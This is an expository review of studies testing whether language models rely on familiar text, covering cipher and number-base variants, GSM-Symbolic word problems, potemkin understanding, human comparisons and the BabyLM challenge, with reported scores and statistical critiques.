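Nobody can list everything a model trained on the web ought to know, but a tester can take problems the model solves and change a feature that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands them. This could be how likely the text of the right answer is, the convention a problem assumes, or the names and asides in its wording. If the score falls, the model was relying at least partly on the familiar versions.

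Most of these experiments concern meaning in the sense of what a rule or description implies. The cipher experiments concern only form, since a model can decode a message without knowing what it is about, but they do show whether the model has learned a rule it can apply to any input.

### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should play no part. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including sorting, counting and decoding shift ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which turns A into N, is known as rot-13, and people use it on web forums to hide spoilers.

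One of the sentences encoded in rot-13 was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users." The code turns "Copyright" into "Pbclevtug", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers it, so P becomes C, b becomes o and c becomes p. GPT-4 answered, "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users." Someone decoding letter by letter might occasionally miscount, but would be unlikely to turn "Copyright" into another nine-letter English word. GPT-4 decoded most of the sentence correctly and replaced the two hard words with plausible ones of the same length.

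To measure the effect, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by substituting unlikely words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and then shuffled the words of those versions ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). Decoding takes the same steps for all three. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. Asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when the answer was improbable.

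Bayes' rule suggests why. The probability that a candidate sentence is the right decoding of a coded message is proportional to a product:

P(sentence | code) ∝ P(code | sentence) × P(sentence)

A perfect decoder gives the first factor a value of zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second factor, how common each sentence is, makes no difference. An imperfect decoder gives the first factor a value above zero for several sentences. Suppose the first factor favours the right sentence over a rival by 10 to 1, but the rival is 50 times as common in ordinary text. The product then favours the rival by 5 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training pushes a model towards answers that look as if it had done this calculation, not that it actually does it. The same tendency helps people read smudged letters, and it causes errors only when the right answer is unusual.

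They also compared common tasks with rare variants that are no more complicated. The table shows GPT-4's scores.

| Common task | Score | Variant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
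| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort in descending order | 80% |

Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so it appears in many accounts of ciphers. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a control for the fourth task. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. It mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 handled those two orders equally well, so reversing an order was not what made the fourth task difficult.

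On shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3. A learner that had the general rule would also manage a shift of 2. In the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, a shift of 13 (rot-13) is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mixture of documents.

Tokenisation probably doesn't explain the failures on tasks about letters, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. The prompts are a more serious limitation, since they mostly asked for the answer without encouraging GPT-4 to work through the steps. McCoy and colleagues say that better prompts can raise scores substantially. They claim only that the rare variants are harder for the model, and GPT-4's score of 2% for a shift of 2 doesn't show that it lacked the rule.

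A reasoning model writes out steps before answering, so testing one gives a better idea of how much of the effect depends on answering at once. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. The difference between common and rare variants almost disappeared on the original tasks. For example, o1-preview joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, against 3% for GPT-4. The difference returned on harder versions. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded rot-13 better than a shift of 12 when the hidden sentence was improbable, though not when it was highly probable.

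The probability of the answer still strongly affected o1-preview's accuracy. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is larger, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

OpenAI hides o1's intermediate steps but reports their length in tokens, and o1-preview generally used more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, a difference that a test of accuracy alone would have missed because accuracy was almost the same on both tasks. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the remaining effect of probability. The model may still favour probable words as it writes each step, or it may favour probable answers when choosing between lines of reasoning. They propose giving models tools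 that involve no probabilities, such as a program that runs code.

Frequency also matters in models trained on images paired with captions. In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues compared how often a concept appeared in the training data of such models with how well the models recognised it. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the frequency. If a tenfold increase in examples of a concept raises accuracy by a certain amount, raising it by the same amount again takes another tenfold increase. Collecting more web data therefore improves recognition of rare concepts, but slowly.

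### Changed conventions

Similarly, Razeghi and colleagues found that language models calculate better with numbers that occur often in their training data. Wu, Qiu and colleagues, who cite this finding in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), asked whether models also do better with task rules that occur often in that data. They changed one convention in each of eleven tasks that models did well on, then tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2.

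In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 46 and 35, a person adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so they write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 82. In base 10 the answer is 81. The method is the same in both, so a model that had learned it should only need to carry at nine instead of ten.

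A model might fail at base-9 addition because it has ignored or misread the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task. For arithmetic, they asked which number follows a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, and a model that has missed the instruction will answer 19. A model that passes the check but fails the additions has recognised the change of base but cannot reliably add in it.

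GPT-4 usually passed the checks, but it and the other models did substantially worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones. In some cases accuracy on two-digit addition fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on "drop D", which guitarists often use. When Wu and colleagues put up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's scores in the unusual bases rose and then levelled off, still well below its score in base 10.

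The other tasks changed conventions similarly. The models had to work out what programs would do in ThonPy, an invented programming language identical to Python except that lists begin at position 1 rather than 0. They judged whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped places. They also wrote code to draw objects upside down or on their side. The check for this task was to include a line at the top of the picture and turn that line too. GPT-4 passed this check, but it often left the object itself upright or drew a cruder version.

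Wu and colleagues asked language models whether a set of premises implied a conclusion. All of the models did better when more of the premises were true in the real world, and when a valid conclusion was also true or an invalid one was false. A model that followed only the logic would do equally well whether or not the statements were true, so the models' answers partly depended on whether the conclusion was plausible rather than on whether it followed.

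The main difficulty in interpreting these results is that a changed task may be harder for anyone, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Numbers are sometimes longer in base 9 than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit. A musician asked for the seventh note of a familiar tune in a new key may need two steps instead of one, recalling the note in the usual key and then transposing it. People given little time might also do worse in base 9. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people would manage the change if they had enough time. They answer the objection about time by pointing to the worked examples, which should have helped a model that only needed more information.

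In "Reasoning or Reciting?", models scored above chance on most of the changed tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version usually did better on the changed one. The same was true of individual problems. For example, the chords that GPT-4 placed correctly on a standard guitar were also easier for it on a retuned guitar. The paper does not conclude that the models only recite, because remembered answers alone would not carry over in this way.

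These scores come from 2023 models. Joining the second letters of words is also a familiar task with one convention changed, and o1-preview did it almost perfectly in 2024. The gap has therefore probably closed for some tasks this simple, at least in models that write out their steps. Harder changes may still expose it, as the lists of words that all began with i and the improbable sentences did for o1-preview.

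### Changed names and numbers

Tests of school arithmetic change the wording of problems but keep the convention. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The problems are on the web, so high scores could partly reflect contamination of the training data. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, replacing the names and numbers with variables and listing the values that keep the answer sensible. They then generated 50 new problems from each template and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000, with eight solved examples in the prompt.

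They also made harder versions by adding conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. The hardest version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10. The call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount. Another set of problems contained a clause that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

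| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft, small) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 language models on a set of problems and on new versions with different names or numbers. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was more than one standard deviation from the average on the new versions, usually above it. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers hypothesised that language models do not carry out genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

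The evidence from changing names and numbers is weaker than this suggests. GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point, and o1-preview did worse on the new names and numbers than on the problems with two more conditions, which implies that the differences between its scores are mostly noise. Adding conditions makes a problem longer, so a lower score is expected. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 81% of four-step problems and 66% of eight-step problems, even if it reasons the same way on both.

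Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, examined the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it notable that a model's score varied between the 50 sets of 100 problems, by more than 12 points in the case of Gemma 2 9B. But some variation is inevitable when a model is not always right. If it solves each problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is

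√( p(1 − p) / 100 )

Gemma 2 9B solved 79.1% of the new problems. If every problem had been equally hard, the standard deviation of its scores would have been about 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0, probably because some templates were reliably easy for the model and others reliably difficult.

This calculation shows that the spread adds no evidence beyond the average score, but it doesn't explain why the model sometimes gets a problem wrong after solving the same problem with different numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues think a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much. Ivanova and colleagues answer that people also drop a carried digit or copy a number wrongly, and that such slips are separate from working out which operations a problem requires.

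Ivanova and colleagues also found that the new problems were sometimes harder. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the remaining 14 are bouncy balls, which is the answer. The template for new versions allowed only totals between 100 and 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it could not generate the original problem. They measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different sizes, and used this to estimate how often each model would get all the arithmetic in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

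In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that two models they checked add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They also defended their significance test, which treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. They accept that the decline is not statistically significant if the test instead treats that score as a sample with its own error, as Ivanova and colleagues recommend. Treating it as a sample seems better, since 100 other problems would have produced a slightly different score.

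Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, comparing each problem with its own variants. Eight models showed a significant change. The new problems contained larger numbers, and once they allowed for this, the change remained significant in only four of the eight. They also tried four other prompts, which reworded the solved examples, laid out the given quantities under headings, or asked for a short program that a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant with any of these prompts.

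Eight of 20 models is still more than the one expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and a test with only 100 original problems can miss a small decline. New names and numbers therefore seem to lower the scores of some small open models from 2023 and 2024. For the strongest models of that period, the effect was already negligible or too small to measure.

### Irrelevant clauses

Irrelevant clauses caused much larger falls in accuracy, which sampling error can't explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. Asked how much he should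 pay now, o1-preview answered $261.90, last year's price.

These mistakes concern what a description implies, such as that small kiwis are still kiwis, so they are more relevant to the critics' case than the evidence from ciphers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to turn certain phrases into certain operations, such as "discount" into multiplication, regardless of the phrase's role in the problem. To help the models, they showed them eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Some of the weaker models improved greatly, but others, including Llama 3 8B, barely improved.

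*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a new version of the test with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. The accuracy of all three models fell by about as much as in the original study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses by whether a sensible reader might take them into account, and classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

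The post concludes that the models were making a reasonable guess about why the questioner had mentioned the extra fact. This is plausible for some clauses. In one that GPT-5.5 rejected, reviewers later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers, which would change the total. People also assume that a questioner mentions things for a reason.

But the filter may have removed part of the effect that the test was meant to measure. If language models tend to misread the same kind of clause, a model judge will tend to label that clause ambiguous, leaving problems that models solve easily. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause saying that some items "last month … were on sale for €12 each", which closely resembles the remark about last year's prices that misled o1-preview. A person asked for today's cost would ignore both. Claude Opus also judged the clauses and kept 36%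 of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the two judges often disagreed. The losses were negligible with either judge, but human judgements and human scores on the problems would be a better standard.

Plainly irrelevant clauses no longer lower newer models' accuracy, but clauses whose relevance is arguable still do. GPT-4o also passed the filtered test, although its accuracy had dropped from 94.9% to 63.1% in the original. Ambiguous clauses may have caused much of that drop, but nobody outside Apple can check how many there were.

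### Definition and use

Some tests reword a problem and check whether a model can still solve it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different test, which asks a model to do two things that go together in people, such as defining a word and using it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, fake settlements that supposedly hid the lack of real ones.

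Their argument is about exams. An exam contains only a few of the questions that someone could ask about a subject, yet it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and will also write faulty haikus. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can use the idea. Mancoridis and colleagues write an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example or statement as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. A keystone S is a small set of questions that no person can get entirely right without holding f*. A model has potemkin understanding if

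f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The model answers the exam questions correctly but gets the concept wrong in a way that a person would not.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly: to decide whether something was an example, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme as required, and then recognised that they didn't.

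The potemkin rate measures how often models misapplied a concept after defining it correctly. It was 0.40 for producing examples, 0.40 for editing, and 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example. Guessing on the last task would be right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate to make guessing score 1. The models were therefore wrong about 27% of the time on that task.

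Another test checked whether models contradicted themselves. A model wrote an example of a concept, or something that deliberately was not one, and in a separate conversation had to say which it was. On the same doubled scale, the rate of disagreement was 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for Claude 3.5 and only 0.03 for the reasoning model o3-mini. A third test had each model write new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answer them, and then grade its answers. In one case Claude correctly worked out that people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. The overall rate was 0.62, or about 31% disagreement. On this test o3-mini did no better than average, at 0.66, even though it had been consistent about its own examples.

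The argument depends heavily on the assumption about people, which Mancoridis and colleagues support with examples of absurd mistakes, without giving people the same tasks. Teachers know students who can recite a definition and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that a student who defines the quadratic formula may need to use it a few times before anyone trusts the definition. They simulated a stricter exam that also required several correct classifications, and found that passing it made a model only slightly more likely to get ten further questions right. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would manage it in only 35% of cases.

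Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. A model writes a poem one token at a time and cannot go back to change a line, so it may fail to rhyme and then notice the failure, as a person composing in their head might. In the psychology tasks, models had to say whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, and experts supplied the answers. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a stranger is committing the sunk cost fallacy, but the tasks counted any disagreement with the experts as the model's mistake.

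These objections could lower the rates considerably, but they don't explain why a model would define a slant rhyme, produce one and then deny that it is one. Contamination also can't easily hide this problem, because although a model can learn to repeat definitions from web text, its own new example has no published label to remember. The results justify treating a correct definition as weak evidence of understanding in models of 2024 and early 2025. They aren't an estimate for the much stronger models of late 2026, and models differ so much that it is risky to apply the averages to any one of them.

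### What a gradual decline implies

In all four kinds of test, models did better on familiar versions of a task, but their performance rarely collapsed completely. A learner that had only stored text would answer familiar questions correctly and do no better than chance on the rest, while one that had only the general rule would do equally well on both. Most of the models fall somewhere between the two.

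GPT-4 decoded 13% of the shuffled sentences correctly. A sentence like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" has almost certainly never appeared in encoded form on a forum, and nobody could decode it exactly by luck, so GPT-4 must have applied the letter substitution, at least word by word. The score therefore rules out pure recall of sentences, though it is too low for reliable mastery. Similarly, the answer to a word problem like the one about kiwis could be any of hundreds of numbers, so a model that guessed would almost never be right, but GPT-4o solved 63.1% of the problems with an added clause.

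GPT-4 scored 76% with a shift of 3 but only 2% with a shift of 2, and some models fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero in base 9. In those tests, the models had a method for the common case and almost none for the rare one. This is strong evidence that they weren't using a general rule under those conditions. It is weaker evidence that models can't use one under any conditions, because o1-preview later solved many of the rare variants when it could write out steps.

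Two different patterns of failure can also produce the same average score. A model that scores 63% might handle some kinds of clause every time and others never, which would mean it misunderstands particular kinds of statement that a critic can name. Or it might handle every kind 63% of the time, which would mean it understands them all but is unreliable. The results in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* favour the first explanation, because the models' losses in accuracy depended on the clause's content and not merely on its presence. Publishing scores for each template and each kind of clause would help distinguish the two patterns more than another overall average would.

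Language models still rely on familiar forms in 2026. On Jiang and Zhai's puzzles with 2,048 names, GPT-5.4 did far worse when some statements were reversed and the order was changed, although the answer was the same. Simple sorting tasks and plain word problems no longer expose this reliance, so testers need longer or stranger ones.

The reason the strongest models improved is less clear. Post-training rewards correct answers to large numbers of puzzles, so second-letter acronyms and unusual number bases may have become familiar. The same training may instead have taught a general way of working through steps, which would carry over to new puzzles. OpenAI has not published the data that would distinguish these explanations for o1-preview. Its cipher scores still show the probability effect, which suggests that its method, however general, still depends partly on what people usually write.

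## Comparisons with human readers and learners

Most researchers who changed ciphers, number bases and word problems did not test people on the changed tasks. Other researchers have asked people and models the same questions, and some have compared how the two learn. A child learns a language from far fewer words than a model does, but has much other evidence.

### Who kissed whom

Dentella, Günther and colleagues put 40 short questions to seven chat models and 400 native speakers of English in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023; published in Scientific Reports in 2024). The questions test whether a reader can tell what a sentence implies about who did what to whom. One item states that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy, which she did. Another states that "Steve hugged Molly and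 Donna was kissed by Molly" and asks, "was Molly kissed?", to which the expected answer is no.

Half the items name three people and half name five, and half the correct answers are "yes". The items contain common verbs and no pronouns or negations. Dentella and colleagues asked each model every question three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. They called the answers to a question stable if all three agreed. Random yes/no answers would be stable for 25% of questions.

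The seven models together did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than guessing. According to the regression estimates, a typical model was right about 44% of the time when it could write freely and about 69% when it had to answer in one word. When writing freely, it gave three matching answers an estimated 71% of the time, compared with 91% for a typical person. Gemini's answers were among the most stable, at 80%, but they were often wrong, so chance does not explain its mistakes. Of the 400 people, 51 made no mistakes.

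Some of the models' answers were also strange. When told that "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and asked whether anyone read to Franck, Gemini replied that it could not tell without more information, such as what John was reading. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a mechanism for combining the meanings of words according to grammar, which is a claim about compositionality.

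They ran the tests in December 2023 (February 2024 for Gemini), so the models are now nearly three years old. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran the questions on newer models and 120 new people in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*. In December 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every question correctly.

The new participants did worse than the original ones, who had scored about 90%. Those who could see the sentences and the question together scored 85.2%, and those who saw the question only after the sentences had disappeared scored 73.0%. Rakshit and colleagues attribute the drop from 90% to 85.2% to two very easy attention checks, which they say the original study counted in its scores. Dentella and colleagues say they left the checks out. Even if the checks were counted, adding 5% of trials that everybody gets right would raise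 85.2% only to about 85.9%, so most of the difference has some other cause.

The human score of 85.2% is a fairer comparison than 73% because the models had the whole text available, and a person who has forgotten which of five people kissed which may have understood every sentence. By that score, ChatGPT-4 is about level with people and the other 2023 models are behind. Rakshit and colleagues consider 73% the better measure of comprehension because people seldom reread what they have understood, which would put GPT-4 and Falcon ahead of people.

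The marking also made the older models look worse than they were. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to judge the models' 840 longer answers. Using a threshold of 80% agreement, they found that the original study had wrongly marked 191 answers as incorrect and 54 as correct, a net gain of about 16 percentage points for the models. Falcon, for example, had received no credit for correctly stating that Molly laughed at Andrew. Llama 2 also gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on all 40 questions, so its score of 66% reflects its performance more than its competence.

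Contamination could also have helped the newer models get perfect scores. Dentella and colleagues had put their questions online before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Rakshit and colleagues reused them unchanged. Testing the models on versions with new names and verbs would easily settle this.

Like people, Bard and Gemini made more mistakes on the 40% of items where the question is about kissing, hugging or greeting. These actions are usually mutual, so someone who hears that Molly kissed Donna may reasonably suppose that Donna kissed her back.

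Dentella and colleagues begin their study with grammar judgements that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 got wrong according to linguists. For example, GPT-3 rejected "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", which is grammatical. When Rakshit and colleagues had people rate new sentences of the same seven types, the ratings conflicted with the linguists' verdicts on six of the types. GPT-3's rejection is therefore similar to how people ordinarily respond. Its suggested correction is a clearer error, because it has the nurse hiring a patient, which gets the relations between the people wrong.

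### Mistakes that people share

Even a test that most people fail can be informative if models fail it in the same way. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) examine how much the topic of a logical problem affects the answer when it should make no difference. They wrote new problems to avoid training-data contamination and gave them to 985 people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2.

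One task was to judge whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Suppose that all students read, and that some people who read write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might not be students, but people often accept the argument. If "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", the logic is the same, but people are much less likely to accept the argument because the conclusion is hard to believe.

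Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. They mainly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusions were unbelievable, but this tendency was weaker. Problems that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models, and the models were less confident on problems that took people longer. On a much easier task, with questions such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both did well and the topic hardly mattered. Gemini models showed similar effects, but all the models in the study date from 2022 to early 2024.

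These results weaken the inference from a mistake to a lack of understanding, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Suppose a model with a human grasp of language would do the same. Even if a model without one were certain to accept the argument, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so the mistake would be almost no evidence of which kind of model made it. People who could reread the questions about kissing and hugging were wrong only about 15% of the time, so a mistake on those could have a likelihood ratio of up to 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7.

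The same reasoning applies to the finding by Wu and colleagues that models judge logic better when the premises are true, because people do too. The people were not following logic either, but nobody concludes that they did not know what "student" and "professor" mean. Someone whose answer depends on whether a conclusion is believable must have some idea of what it means. A model might instead have only a record of which statements people tend to make.

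Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similarity between people's and models' mistakes. Models may have copied people's faulty inferences from the training text. Or people and models may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which helps people in daily life and helps models predict text. If models only copied the mistakes, the similarity is poor evidence that they share the understanding behind them. Researchers could separate the explanations by controlling the training data, as others have done with artificial worlds.

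People and models differed more on the Wason selection task, a card puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could break it. Most people choose D and 3, the cards named in the rule. They do better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In one study, even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

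Lampinen and colleagues required everyone to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. People as a whole did not beat guessing. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat it, and only with realistic rules. The larger models generally did better than people, and two of them beat guessing even with arbitrary rules. The models also made different mistakes from people. They turned over the equivalent of the F more often and were less likely to choose the two cards that the rule mentions. Some of this difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

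An unfamiliar pattern of mistakes therefore suggests that a model works differently from a person, but it does not show that the model understands less, since the models here also scored better. Mistakes are stronger evidence of poor understanding when people rarely make them and nothing else about the task explains them. Gemini's answer about Franck is a mistake of this kind, and a model's failure at a simple sum would be too. Dentella and colleagues add that people can correct themselves when they think again. Some models can do something similar, since strong models did better on the abstract card problems when they were made to write out their reasoning.

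### The number of words a child hears

Models may also differ from people in how much language they need. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech not addressed to them. That amounts to 10 to 35 million words by age five and 24 to 84 million by age twelve.

Meta trained Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, this is 1.5 trillion words. Compared with a twelve-year-old, the ratio is between

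1.5 trillion / 84 million ≈ 18,000 and 1.5 trillion / 24 million ≈ 62,500

Llama 2 was trained on between about 43,000 and 150,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard, and a five-year-old already speaks fluently. Someone who heard 7 million words a year would need more than 200,000 years to hear as many words as Llama 2 was trained on.

Warstadt and colleagues put the gap between the number of words in a model's training set and the number a child hears at three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) puts it at five or six, and the calculation above gives four to five. If a child hears 100 million words, a gap of five orders means a training set of 10 trillion words. Current models are still typically trained on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to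 study infant syntax learning* (2026).

The gap in exposure to words was already large for GPT-2. Its 40 gigabytes of training text contain roughly 7 billion words, assuming six characters a word, which is about 80 times the most that a twelve-year-old has heard. A child of that age can still work out how many frogs are left on a log.

But the ratio exaggerates how inefficiently models learn language. A child learns one or two languages and some facts about their surroundings, whereas Llama 2's training text also covered programming, law, chemistry and many other subjects that most twelve-year-olds don't know. To find out how much text a model needs to learn language alone, researchers have to train one on about as many words as a child encounters.

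### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, invites researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, about what a child hears before adolescence, or at most 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first round, more than half of the text the organisers supplied was speech, such as conversations and film subtitles, and about 40% was suitable for children.

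The main test of grammar, BLiMP, contains pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, includes questions about whether one sentence implies another. A third test, MSGS, measures whether a model sorts sentences by a grammatical rule or by the presence of a particular word. In one part, every training sentence with an adjective also contains the word "the", and the model then has to sort "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked". A score of 1 means that it always used the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always used the word.

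The table gives results from the 2023 round for ELC-BERT (the winning design), the organisers' best baseline model, and Llama 2.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 |

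ELC-BERT, trained on about as many words as a child encounters, matched Llama 2 on grammar, and the best entry in the competition scored about 3 points below people. ELC-BERT also had a stronger preference for grammatical rules than Llama 2 did, while earlier models of a similar type had needed over a billion words to develop any. The results count against the strong nativist view that nobody could learn grammar from so few words without an inborn grammar, since ELC-BERT had none.

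Unlike a child, the winner trained by filling in missing words, and it went through the 100 million words more than 450 times. Counting repeats, it read about 44 billion words, or over 500 childhoods' worth. Warstadt and colleagues accept that this is not a plausible account of how children learn. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited models to 1 billion words including repeats. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no competition entry in that round's 100-million-word text-only category beat the baselines, which included the previous year's winning design.

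Changes to the network's design and training task helped most. Using short passages of text and learning from a second model trained on the same words also helped. The most popular idea, which 13 of the 31 teams tried in 2023, was to imitate a child's progress by starting with simple sentences and moving on to harder ones, but it rarely made much difference.

The models learned much less about meaning than about grammar. Their GLUE scores stayed below those of people and Llama 2, even though the small models received extra training on each GLUE task. Without that training, the organisers' baselines did no better than chance. In the 2025 round, models scored little above chance (50%) on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge. In another test, models read descriptions of objects going into and out of boxes and had to say what each box contained, much like Marcus's question about the frogs. Scores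 varied widely and did not rise steadily with more training text.

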